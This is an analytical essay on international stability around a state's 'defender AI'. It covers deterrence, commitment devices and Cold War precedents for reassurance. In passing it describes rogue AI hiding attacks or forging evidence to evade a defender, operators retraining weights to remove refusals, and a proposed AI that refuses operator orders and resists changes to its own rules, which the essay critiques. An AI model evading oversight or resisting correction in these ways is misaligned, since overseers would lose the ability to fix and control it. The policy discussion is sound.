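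The defender would also protect A's data centres from hackers, and cyberattack is probably B's easiest way of stopping A. Once the defender worked well, B might have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing. So even if B doesn't think the defender is dangerous yet, B may sabotage it now because it won't be able to later.

### How costly is an early attack?

Setting c at 10 and V_B at 100 makes war look less harmful than it would be between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. If c were 60 rather than 10, and B were sure that A would gain its advantage, B would wait unless it thought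 A was more than 60% likely to exploit that advantage.

A covert cyberattack might lower B's payoff by only 2. In that case B would attack if it thought exploitation more than 2% likely, and hardly any signal could bring its estimate below that. B would therefore most likely respond to a defender it distrusts with quiet sabotage rather than open war. But an early attack always works in the game, while Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. If B expected them to fail, it would have less reason to try.

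B might also rush out a powerful AI of its own, an option the game leaves out. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system because the other side might launch first. This would be an especially bad result for a defender AI, since A would have built it to stop rogue AI but frightened B into building a system more likely to go rogue.

### Should B rely on threats instead?

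Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no reassurance could be good enough. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might invent weapons that overwhelm its rivals or even undermine nuclear deterrence. They say that American promises to use such an AI only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

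They defend a strategy that Hendrycks proposed earlier in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. The clearest trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human involvement. States would start with milder interventions and escalate if the rival pressed on, while negotiating over what each would tolerate and how to check it. In the game, B would stop A from ever reaching the third step, so B wouldn't have to trust A.

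Hendrycks and Khoja think these threats are practical for now. Advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also think threats can lead to cooperation, because wary rivals won't agree to limits that nobody can enforce.

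Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja rule out trust without considering whether a state could deliberately build it. But they expect their own measures to fall short if B is convinced both that A will gain a decisive advantage and that A wants to use it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how sure real governments will be of both points. Patell and Guest argue that governments should compare restraint with other strategies, but they don't claim it is the best one.

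In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects to threats to attack a rival's AI sites. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. No obvious moment would justify an attack either, so each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. A state that believed the threat might also rush to build superintelligence, because it could then prevent the attack.

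Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country total control. Mazarr's proposed alternative includes formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, restraint in using new AI capabilities, and better intelligence about rivals. Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and relies most on resilience, such as much stronger cybersecurity and infrastructure that can keep running after an attack. Resilience would also help in Patell and Guest's game. If B lost 40 instead of 100 when exploited, it could tolerate a 25% chance that A would exploit it, instead of 10%.

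Much of this dispute depends on how fast AI would shift the balance of power. Powell's model supports Mazarr if the shift is slow, but is much less encouraging if it is fast. Miles Brundage, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the dangerous phase to last months to years, which they think is long enough for rivals to notice and respond. Nobody has seen such a transition, so B would have to plan for a fast one even if it thought a slow one more likely.

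It isn't clear that threats would work better than reassurance. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that the strategy would work as described. They are one researcher's guesses, but all three things would have to happen for the strategy to work that way.

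Hendrycks and Khoja also say their strategy has the benefit that stopping a reckless AI project may prevent a rogue AI. Stopping a working defender would instead increase the risk from rogue AI.

Both strategies depend on B knowing what A is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service, and American officials might order sabotage because they mistake it for a race to superintelligence. B could just as easily miss real progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than American ones. Brundage doubts that anything visible from outside a data centre could show whether its work is civilian or military.

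A's precautions could make this harder. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that it can survive a first strike, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting it too heavily could look like a drastic escalation.

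## How can a state bind itself over how its defender AI is used?

State B can safely leave A's defender alone if A would lose more than it gained by turning the defender on B, or if A had no way of doing so. A reliable arrangement of this kind can greatly affect whether people fight. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) describes an experiment in which 70 Harvard students ran imaginary countries that bargained over 10 points. Country A demanded a share, and Country B could accept or go to war, which would leave each side with 3 points. If B accepted, A became stronger, and a war would now leave A with 5 points and B with 1. In some rounds A could then raise its demand, while in others the computer held A to its original one.

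The games ended in war 59% of the time when A was free to raise its demand and 20% of the time when it wasn't. Players who had that freedom went back on 93% of their agreements. Their opponents mostly expected this, since 89% of the wars in those rounds began before A had grown stronger. When Quek switched the rules halfway through, war rose in a single round from 22% of games to 67% among players who lost the computer's protection, and fell from 63% to 25% among those who gained it. The journal version, *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015), pairs these results with a study of Japan's decisions before the Pacific War, when an American oil embargo was about to weaken Japan and its leaders moved quickly towards fighting.

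The students could trust the computer completely, but no government has anything that reliable for restraining its own AI. B would have to ask how close each real device comes to that reliability. Suppose A commits to keep its defender off machines outside A's territory unless the other state consents. The table gives rough answers to four questions B might ask about that commitment.

| Device | What would A lose by breaking it? | Who could undo it, and how fast? | What can B see? | Does it cover A's next defender? |
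|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Some reputation | A's leader, immediately | The words | Yes, if the wording does |
| Law requiring legislative approval | Reputation, and a fight with legislators | The legislature, in weeks or months; government lawyers sooner | The text, but not secret operations | Yes, if the wording does |
| Published rules that the AI is trained to follow | Reputation | Anyone who can retrain the AI, probably in days | The rules, but not which AI is in use | Only if A trains it the same way |
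| Chips deposited abroad | The chips | The host country, or A by force | The chips | Mostly, because A forfeits them whichever system it uses |
| Active shield | Nothing, since A isn't supposed to be able to break it | Engineers who tamper with it or build a replacement | Little without inspections | No |
| Automatic loss of key assets | The assets | Whoever controls the trigger | Little without inspections | Only if the trigger does |

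Pledges and laws can cover every AI A ever builds, but A can easily get around them. Technical limits are harder to get around, but they apply only to the machines that contain them.

### Public pledges

The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China, among other places. A pledge about a defender could be more specific. If A's president promises that the defender will never access a foreign machine without consent, one proven intrusion would show that A broke its word. B would learn much less from a promise to use AI "responsibly", because such a promise would be much harder to break.

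A's record matters too. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis. In the scenario, China demanded recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations. They randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more. Respondents judged how likely China was to challenge American forces even if it got the islands.

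On a five-point scale, belief in China's assurance was 0.34 points higher if China had kept the earlier deal and 0.18 points lower if China was the stronger side. Cebul and colleagues found no sign that a good record helped a strong China less than a weak one, or that it made China's threats less believable. This suggests that A could build a reputation for restraint without inviting attack. But regional superiority is a far smaller lead than the one B fears, and nobody yet has a record of restraint with a defender AI.

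Another problem with the experiment is that the China that went back on its deal had also bullied Vietnam, so respondents may have been reacting to the bullying. Takei's 2025 experiment, which Patell and Guest cite, tested the effect of a broken commitment separately. All 1,515 American participants read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, but only some read that this broke an earlier commitment to peace. Reading about the broken commitment lowered belief in the country's future promises by 0.40 points for China and 0.16 for Japan, on a scale from 1 to 4. It didn't make participants significantly less willing to work with either government.

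Both experiments measured how foreigners would react, and they suggest that A would lose some credibility abroad by breaking its pledge. If other countries are as lenient towards allies as the Americans were towards Japan, A would lose the least credibility with its own allies, whose opinion it probably values most.

A's own voters are a less reliable check. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) argues that a public that dislikes inconsistency should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Its survey experiment found that Americans did disapprove of such a leader, but Takei and Paolino failed to replicate the result in 2023. Even if the result held, it might not apply to a quiet intrusion into B's power grid, because voters have their own reasons to dislike being taken into a war but would see no harm to themselves from the intrusion.

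Audience costs may also be ill-suited to this problem. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* finds that they reduce the likelihood of conflict only when the main concern in a dispute is something other than a commitment problem. B's fear that A will break its word once AI has made it stronger is a commitment problem. A pledge is still worth making, because it takes little effort and gives everyone a standard to judge A by.

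### Laws and legislative approval

A could turn the pledge into a law that bars any operation on foreign machines without its legislature's approval. To break the pledge, A's leader would then have to defy legislators as well as B, and repealing the law would probably take a public vote, which would give B some warning. If the legislature is unwilling to refuse approval, the law adds very little to the leader's promise.

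Even in the United States, presidents have found ways around similar rules. The War Powers Resolution lets a president begin limited military action without prior approval, but requires a report to Congress within 48 hours and an end to hostilities within 60 days unless Congress agrees to more. In 2011 government lawyers argued that air strikes on Libya weren't "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. In 2018 they argued that strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 reform bill, which Congress never passed, would have covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. A similar law might not cover a defender AI, which could do its damage within hours and without soldiers.

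A would also want to keep most such operations secret. American presidents must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action, but in extraordinary circumstances they can tell just eight senior members. In some cases presidents can explain themselves afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed. Patell and Guest suggest replacing it with a fixed deadline and informing more committees. For a defender, the law would also need to treat even a brief intrusion as a use of force, and to deal with excuses. The United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as the defence of another country, and A could say that it entered B's networks to protect an ally from a rogue AI.

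B still couldn't see secret operations, but it would know that more people inside A had to be told about them, and some of those people might object or leak. But a new law can also alarm B. Patell and Guest warn, for example, that changing the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons could suggest that the United States has new capabilities it hasn't revealed.

### Rules written into the AI

AI developers often write a specification, a document describing how they want a system to behave, and train the system to follow it. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other states' sovereignty to these specifications. For a defender, the rule might be never to run on, alter or disable a machine in another country without that country's consent, even if its own operators order it to. Unlike a pledge or a law, which restrains A's officials, this rule would have the AI itself refuse their orders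 to break it.

The specification would need to say how the rule applies when, for example, a company based in A owns a data centre in B, or a government agency in B keeps its files on a server in A. Otherwise, A could later decide such cases in its own favour.

B would have larger doubts about whether the AI follows the rule. Training sometimes fails, and users have repeatedly got AI systems to do things their developers had tried to prevent. A's own engineers could do this more easily, because anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) can cheaply train it to stop refusing. So besides testing the defender, B's experts would need evidence that nobody had altered it since the test and that A had no unrestricted copy elsewhere.

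A could make secret changes harder by requiring a public process for every change to the specification, audits whenever anyone removes a restriction, and tight limits on who can use an unrestricted version. Patell and Guest expect such procedures to make the commitment slightly harder to break. They would not stop a government determined to misuse the defender, but its officials would have to involve more people, any of whom might reveal the plan.

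If the AI refused every time, the rule would be a foreclosure guarantee, because A couldn't use the defender against B at all. A could also provide such a guarantee by building an AI that lacks the dangerous ability, but this is difficult for a defender, which has to find flaws in order to patch them. Even an AI that never attacked anything could help A's scientists invent a weapon. Patell and Guest note that a guarantee broad enough to prevent this might also block a lot of useful research.

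### Chips held abroad

A deposit of money that A would forfeit by attacking B has to end at some point, and A could attack once it had the money back. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. A would install a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for ordinary work. Because A could still use the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely. If A broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

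This helps B because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can read an AI's intentions, and because the penalty doesn't depend on A's voters or on which AI carries out the attack. A would lose the chips even if it had replaced its defender, although they would matter less if its newer systems ran mostly on hardware at home.

To keep the deposit from mattering less as A gets richer, Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as A's economy grows, or including things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A government seems unlikely to give up power over a rival to keep its artefacts, but the principle of keeping the deposit valuable to A is sound.

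A might also try to take the chips back by force. If the host destroys them as soon as it sees an attack on B, A has to attack the host and B at the same time, which is harder. The host would want a way to cut the power by hand, because if it could disable the chips only through software, the defender AI might switch off that software first.

Somebody also has to decide whether A broke its promise. B can't be the judge, because it would gain if A lost a large part of its computing power and might invent an intrusion to make that happen. The host also has a motive to cheat, since it could keep the chips. A would want a host that loses something by cheating, and rules about evidence that both sides accept in advance. Finding a country that A and B both trust this much may be harder than building the data centre.

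### Active shields

An active shield is a weapon with built-in limits that prevent its use for attack. Patell and Guest take the idea from *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1980s book about nanotechnology. A weapon that could sense its circumstances might work only in response to aggression, or only inside a set area. Nuclear weapons already have a simpler built-in limit, an electronic lock called a permissive action link, which stops people from firing them without authorisation. But the government that owns the weapon can still use it.

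An attack-triggered defender would stay locked until it detected a rogue AI or an attack on A's networks, and could then pursue the intruder abroad. However, A could stage an outbreak at home to unlock it, and B or the rogue AI could hide a real attack to keep it locked. The rogue AI would have the strongest reason to do so. Patell and Guest add that A and B would struggle to agree on the conditions for unlocking, because each would push for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

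They think a geographical limit would be easier to agree on and harder to fool. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location, which is simpler than determining who started a war. This works less well for software, because a defender in a data centre in A can send commands to a power station in B, and a machine's network address doesn't reliably show where it is. The limit might have to be physical. For example, every cable out of the defender's data centre could run through a filter that blocks foreign traffic, and B's inspectors could check the filter and look for other cables. That would work for a defender used only at home, but A couldn't also use it to hunt rogue AI abroad.

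B would need to believe that A can't remove the limits on its defender AI, isn't building a replacement without them, and doesn't have plenty of other weapons. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because A presumably already has human hackers and ordinary cyberweapons. Even perfect limits on the defender wouldn't affect those, so they would reassure B only about whatever the defender adds.

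The technology isn't ready either. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce limits on what AI can do might take several years to develop. But a shield wouldn't have to be perfect. They credit Drexler with the point that it would be enough to make a defensive strike likely to succeed and a first strike likely to fail. A defender AI might, for example, be able to clean A's own networks quickly but get into B's only slowly and in ways B can detect, leaving B time to respond.

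### Automatic penalties and the Iran precedent

The last device is an automatic penalty. If sensors detected that A had attacked B, they could trigger a mechanism that locks or destroys valuable assets belonging to A. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. The penalty could last for a fixed period, such as a year, so that it wouldn't be permanent if it were triggered by mistake. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may already hold a crude, manual version of this switch. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States.

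The closest diplomatic precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to keep the deal. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions on another state, but vetoing this resolution would bring them back.

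France, Germany and Britain started the process on 28 August 2025. The Council did not pass a resolution to continue the relief, so the sanctions returned at the end of September. A penalty designed in 2015 still worked ten years later, after changes of government in most of the countries involved and despite opposition from two permanent members, Russia and China. This is encouraging for anyone trying to bind a state's future leaders.

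However, the penalty was automatic only in law. Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of the sanctions as invalid, and UN sanctions still depend on governments to enforce them. A switch on a data centre's power supply wouldn't have this weakness. It also wouldn't allow 30 days for argument. That delay would be far too long if A's defender could cripple B's networks in hours, but useful if the alarm turned out to be false.

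The snapback was also a penalty that powerful states arranged for a weaker one. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) uses the Iran negotiations to argue that a coercive demand needs credible assurances as well as credible threats, because the target has to believe that complying will spare it. The snapback contained no penalty for the United States when it left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. State A's position is more like that of the United States than Iran's, and the precedent doesn't show that a powerful state would accept an automatic penalty on itself.

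A's engineers would also have to decide whether anyone could stop the penalty, as the Security Council could have done. Patell and Guest are unsure. If someone can stop it, a dominant A may find a way to make them do so, but if nobody can, a false alarm could be disastrous. Some false alarms would be deliberate. B might forge evidence of an intrusion to shut down A's data centres, and a rogue AI might do the same to get rid of the defender hunting it. Forging a properly authenticated message is probably harder than jamming one, so setting off this penalty falsely may be harder than keeping an active shield locked. With physical sensors such as radar, forging a signal could be easier than jamming one.

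### What happens when A builds a new defender?

A could honour all the limits on its current defender and secretly train another without them. This problem gets harder as AI systems do more to design their successors, because the restricted defender might help build the unrestricted one. Patell and Guest describe a possible answer in which each system refuses to help build a successor unless that successor has the same guarantee, including this refusal.

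Making a defender AI resist changes to its rules could be a bad idea. Developers need to be able to change an AI's goals if they discover a mistake, and many safety researchers regard this ability as a basic protection against AI going rogue. A defender that resists changes would lack part of that protection. Country A might be stuck with badly written rules, and both countries might have trouble correcting the AI that A had built to reassure B about its intentions.

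A more modest approach is to extend the automatic penalty so that A also loses its assets if it builds a powerful AI without the agreed limits. Developers could still correct the AI, but B would need to be able to find a secret training project. If B couldn't, the main deterrent would be the expense of developing a second defender in secret, which a rich government could probably afford.

Patell and Guest suggest using several measures together, since they don't expect any single one to be enough. A might pass a law that covers all its AI systems, train the defender to refuse foreign operations, and deposit chips that it would lose if either safeguard failed. An official who wanted to attack B would then need to get round the law, retrain the AI and accept the loss of the chips. Each step would take time and involve more people, so B would be more likely to notice before the attack. In an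 emergency, A could still be tempted to break all of these commitments at once.

They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the deposit, the shield or the automatic penalty today, and they aren't sure that it should. Each would require it to give up some national sovereignty. The best reason for A to consider them is its own safety, since a war to stop its AI could harm A more than the power to attack B would benefit it. The United States made a similar choice at times during the Cold War by designing its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

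## Does unilateral restraint convince a suspicious rival?

State A could give up some of its defender AI's capabilities without anyone's agreement and let State B see the result. States have sometimes done this with other weapons, and the record is mixed. The United States abandoned biological weapons in 1969, and at about the same time the Soviet Union secretly decided to expand its own programme. When Mikhail Gorbachev cut Soviet forces in the 1980s, he did win over American leaders, but it took him more than four years.

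### The price of looking harmless

Giving up a usable weapon takes away an aggressive state's chance of conquest, but it may also leave a peaceful state less protected. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that costly signals can still reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

Suppose that if A disarms, there is some risk that B will take advantage of it, giving A a payoff of −20. Otherwise, the two sides cooperate. A benign A values cooperation at 10, but an aggressive A values it at only 4 because it would rather dominate B. Staying armed is worth 0 to either type, so a benign A will accept a risk of up to one in three, and an aggressive A a risk of up to one in six. If the risk is 10%, B learns nothing from seeing A disarm, because both types would do it. At 25% only a benign A would disarm, and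 at 40% neither would. Disarming therefore shows that A is benign only if the risk is too high for an aggressive A but still acceptable to a benign one.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that this danger makes reassurance much harder than optimists suppose. If offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a peaceful state can't show that it is peaceful by its choice of weapons. It can only buy fewer, and its rivals learn something from that only if the state becomes more vulnerable as a result.

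Montgomery thinks reassurance gets no easier in the world Jervis considered safest, where offensive and defensive weapons look different and defence has the advantage. Defensive weapons then give so much security for the money that aggressive states buy them too. Giving up a few offensive weapons proves little, so a state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery finds that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when the two kinds of weapon look different and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. A peaceful state can then protect itself with defensive weapons, while an aggressive one still has reason to want offensive ones.

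Charles Glaser is more hopeful in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003). He says that a state seeking security should consider building fewer weapons as well as more, because a build-up can make the security dilemma worse. Restraint might therefore make A safer even though A gives up some power. Glaser also argues that states' beliefs about each other's motives can change as they deal with each other. In 2003 the United States was far stronger than any other state, yet Western Europe wasn't arming against it. Glaser thinks this was partly because Europeans were confident that the United States didn't threaten them. But Europe had been allied with the United States for decades. China had no such history and was much less sure of American aims, and B is probably more like China.

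Restraint is also riskier with some rivals than with others. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) explains that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that a build-up against a merely insecure one can worsen the security dilemma. A therefore also has to judge B's motives before it decides what it can safely give up.

A defender AI seems closer to Montgomery's difficult case than to Glaser's hopeful one, since outsiders can't easily tell an AI built to hunt rogue AI from a weapon. If A did less patching at home, it would become more vulnerable without reassuring anyone. To give B useful evidence of its intentions, A would have to give up some of its ability to pursue rogue AI abroad.

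### America gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins. This meant giving up a working capability, since the programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years, with American and foreign journalists watching, and converted the facilities to other uses. It kept its research on defence against biological attack.

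The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) concludes that sometime between 1969 and 1971 Soviet leaders decided to start a far larger programme, which would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It broke this treaty for about 20 years, until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

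One possible explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were lying. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four Soviet officials around former weapons buildings that were due to become cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the place much as the army had left it. Petrovsky complained afterwards of the visit's "superficiality". Soviet weapons scientists later recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the American programme was continuing in secret.

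American intelligence had encouraged this belief. In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert campaign to convince the Soviet Union, falsely, that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the campaign in its summary of a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, another biological weapons expert. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake by the United States". They think false stories like these led Soviet officials to make more of an anthrax weapon, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

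The other explanation is opportunism. On this view, Soviet leaders believed Nixon, or didn't much care whether he was telling the truth, and wanted the weapons anyway. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that the quickest way to get money for genetic engineering was to promote it as a weapon. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that nobody had done more than he had to win the leaders over.

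The treaty made cheating easy. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, and that the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both from the text they negotiated. Soviet acceptance of a treaty without inspections doesn't prove that Soviet leaders believed Nixon. They had good reason to want inspections if they feared a hidden American programme, but they also disliked letting foreigners inspect Soviet territory.

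The dates don't settle the question either. The decision came before Petrovsky's visit, so a disappointing tour can't have caused it. It probably also came before the United States had finished destroying its stockpile, when Soviet leaders had little evidence beyond Nixon's word. The Soviet documents remain classified, and the KGB briefings might show what the leadership believed or only what it wanted its scientists to believe.

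The two motives probably supported each other. Ovchinnikov's pitch probably relied on the claim that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons, and people who distrusted Nixon were more likely to believe it. The Soviet military also tended to match American weapons even when it had little use for them. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, later said that the Soviet Union saw chemical weapons as secondary but couldn't let the United States be superior in them. Proof that the American programme was over would have made it harder for Ovchinnikov to persuade the military, but wouldn't have changed his own reasons for wanting the money.

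Better evidence of State A's restraint will help if State B doubts that restraint, but it could make things worse if B is an opportunist, because B would then know for certain that A was not competing.

Nixon's decision would have been a fairly weak signal even if Soviet leaders had believed it. The United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so an aggressive America could have made the same sacrifice and remained extremely dangerous. Its scientists also kept their knowledge, and the government could have hidden a new programme in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

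### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1990

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and that August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. In 1986 he also let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and kept testing. The Soviet Union could resume testing at any time, and did so in February 1987.

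The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 had much more effect. It was very unequal, though not unilateral. It abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and according to Gorbachev Foundation (2012), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. These figures add up to the total of 2,692 given by Brookings (2016). A 126-page appendix gave the exact locations of the storage and launch sites, and hundreds of inspectors from both sides watched the destruction.

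Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections may have mattered as much as the missile cuts. National Security Archive (2019) recounts that Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust between the two countries. When Reagan visited Moscow in mid-1988, he took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". The treaty was not the only reason, because Gorbachev was also reforming the country at home and leaving Afghanistan, and the two men had come to like each other.

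Western critics pointed out that the treaty left the huge Soviet army untouched. Gorbachev answered them on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. The cuts included withdrawing 50,000 troops and 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, according to *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008), though *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) puts the number of troops at 240,000. The cuts also included units that specialised in crossing rivers under fire, which an army needs mainly when it is advancing.

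The speech astonished American intelligence. That day Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, was testifying to senators behind closed doors. He had just dismissed a "plausible but totally unfounded story of very large cuts" when news of the speech reached the room. He admitted that if the analysts had predicted such a cut a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy".

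The incoming Bush administration understood what Gorbachev meant by the speech but didn't change its view of Soviet intentions. Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, thought the speech was largely rhetoric and worried that the goodwill it created would weaken Western resolve. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that even after the cuts, Soviet forces would be more than twice the size of America's, and asked whether the cuts would fall on combat troops or construction workers. Some NATO allies didn't want reassurance. Italian officials complained that a shrinking Soviet threat would make it harder to keep up defence spending, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018).

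These doubts had a precedent. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev had announced an even larger unilateral cut, of 1.2 million troops. President Eisenhower's advisers accepted that the cut was real, but they saw that Khrushchev was relying on nuclear missiles, and they soon went back to worrying about those. Khrushchev suspended the cut in 1961, during the Berlin crisis. So American officials already knew that a Soviet leader could give up one kind of force while building a more dangerous one, and could change his mind within two years.

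Bowen argues that American officials recognised troop cuts as sincere when they saw that a Soviet leader was taking a political risk at home to make them. Gorbachev did take such a risk. He was visibly nervous when he told the Politburo about his plan, and he never mentioned the actual numbers there. But the risk also worked against him, because Bush's advisers feared that angry generals would overthrow him and reverse everything. Their fear was reasonable, since resentment in the armed forces fed the coup attempt against him in August 1991. A rival can therefore believe that a leader is sincere and still doubt that his restraint will last.

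In May 1989 Bush still said that "promises are never enough", and that September his administration asked for changes that the Soviet Union would find very hard to reverse. In October, American intelligence reported that the withdrawals were going ahead as promised and would significantly weaken Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. That autumn, Gorbachev let communist governments there fall without sending in troops. Bowen finds that Bush began to change his mind only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December. Early in 1990 Gorbachev agreed to take all Soviet troops out of Czechoslovakia and Hungary by the middle of 1991. An invasion of Western Europe was becoming very hard to imagine, whoever led the Soviet Union.

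### Did Gorbachev have a choice?

Kydd applies the theory of costly signals to Gorbachev. On this reading, an aggressive Soviet leader would have been unwilling to take the risks Gorbachev took, so each large concession gave Western governments a reason to trust him more. In *Power, interests and trust* (1999), Forsberg also describes the end of the Cold War as a process of developing trust, and argues that changes in power can't fully explain it.

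The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was running out of money. Political scientists such as William Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks think material pressures mattered most. Gorbachev told the Politburo in November 1988 that the country spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did. If decline forced the retreat, an aggressive leader might have had to retreat too, so the cuts would be weak evidence of Gorbachev's motives. Some American officials reasoned this way at the time and suspected that he only wanted time to recover before competing again.

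Economic decline explains why Gorbachev wanted to save money better than it explains how he did it. He could have cut the construction workers that the Heritage Foundation asked about and kept his tanks in Germany. He could also have held out for matching American cuts, as the CIA expected. Bowen cites research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista suggesting that economic pressure wasn't strong enough to force unilateral cuts. Most likely, the economy gave Gorbachev a reason to cut something, and the West learned something about his aims from what he chose to cut.

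By 1990 the argument about Gorbachev's motives mattered less, because the Soviet Union was withdrawing the forces it would have needed for a surprise attack. Without them, it would have had trouble attacking even if it were hostile.

State A, by contrast, would be restraining itself while AI made it richer and stronger, so B couldn't attribute the restraint to poverty. That would make A's restraint more informative than Gorbachev's, but A would have much less reason to offer it.

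### Three kinds of restraint for a defender AI

The steps that changed minds were all visible to rivals and hard to reverse, and each took away something an attacker would have badly wanted.

| Step | Could rivals see it? | How hard was it to reverse? | What would an attacker have lost? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ends biological weapons, 1969 | They could see the known stockpile, but not any secret work | Fairly easy | Little, with nuclear weapons still available | The Soviet programme grew |
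| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | Mostly | Very easy | Little | The US kept testing |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, with inspectors on site | Hard | A whole class of missiles | Reagan's trust grew |
| Soviet troop cut, 1988 | Yes, over time | Moderately hard | Some of its best forces for a surprise attack | Bush believed the cut but still doubted Soviet aims |
| Leaving Eastern Europe, 1989–90 | Yes | Very hard | Its bases for invading the West | Bush's doubts eased |

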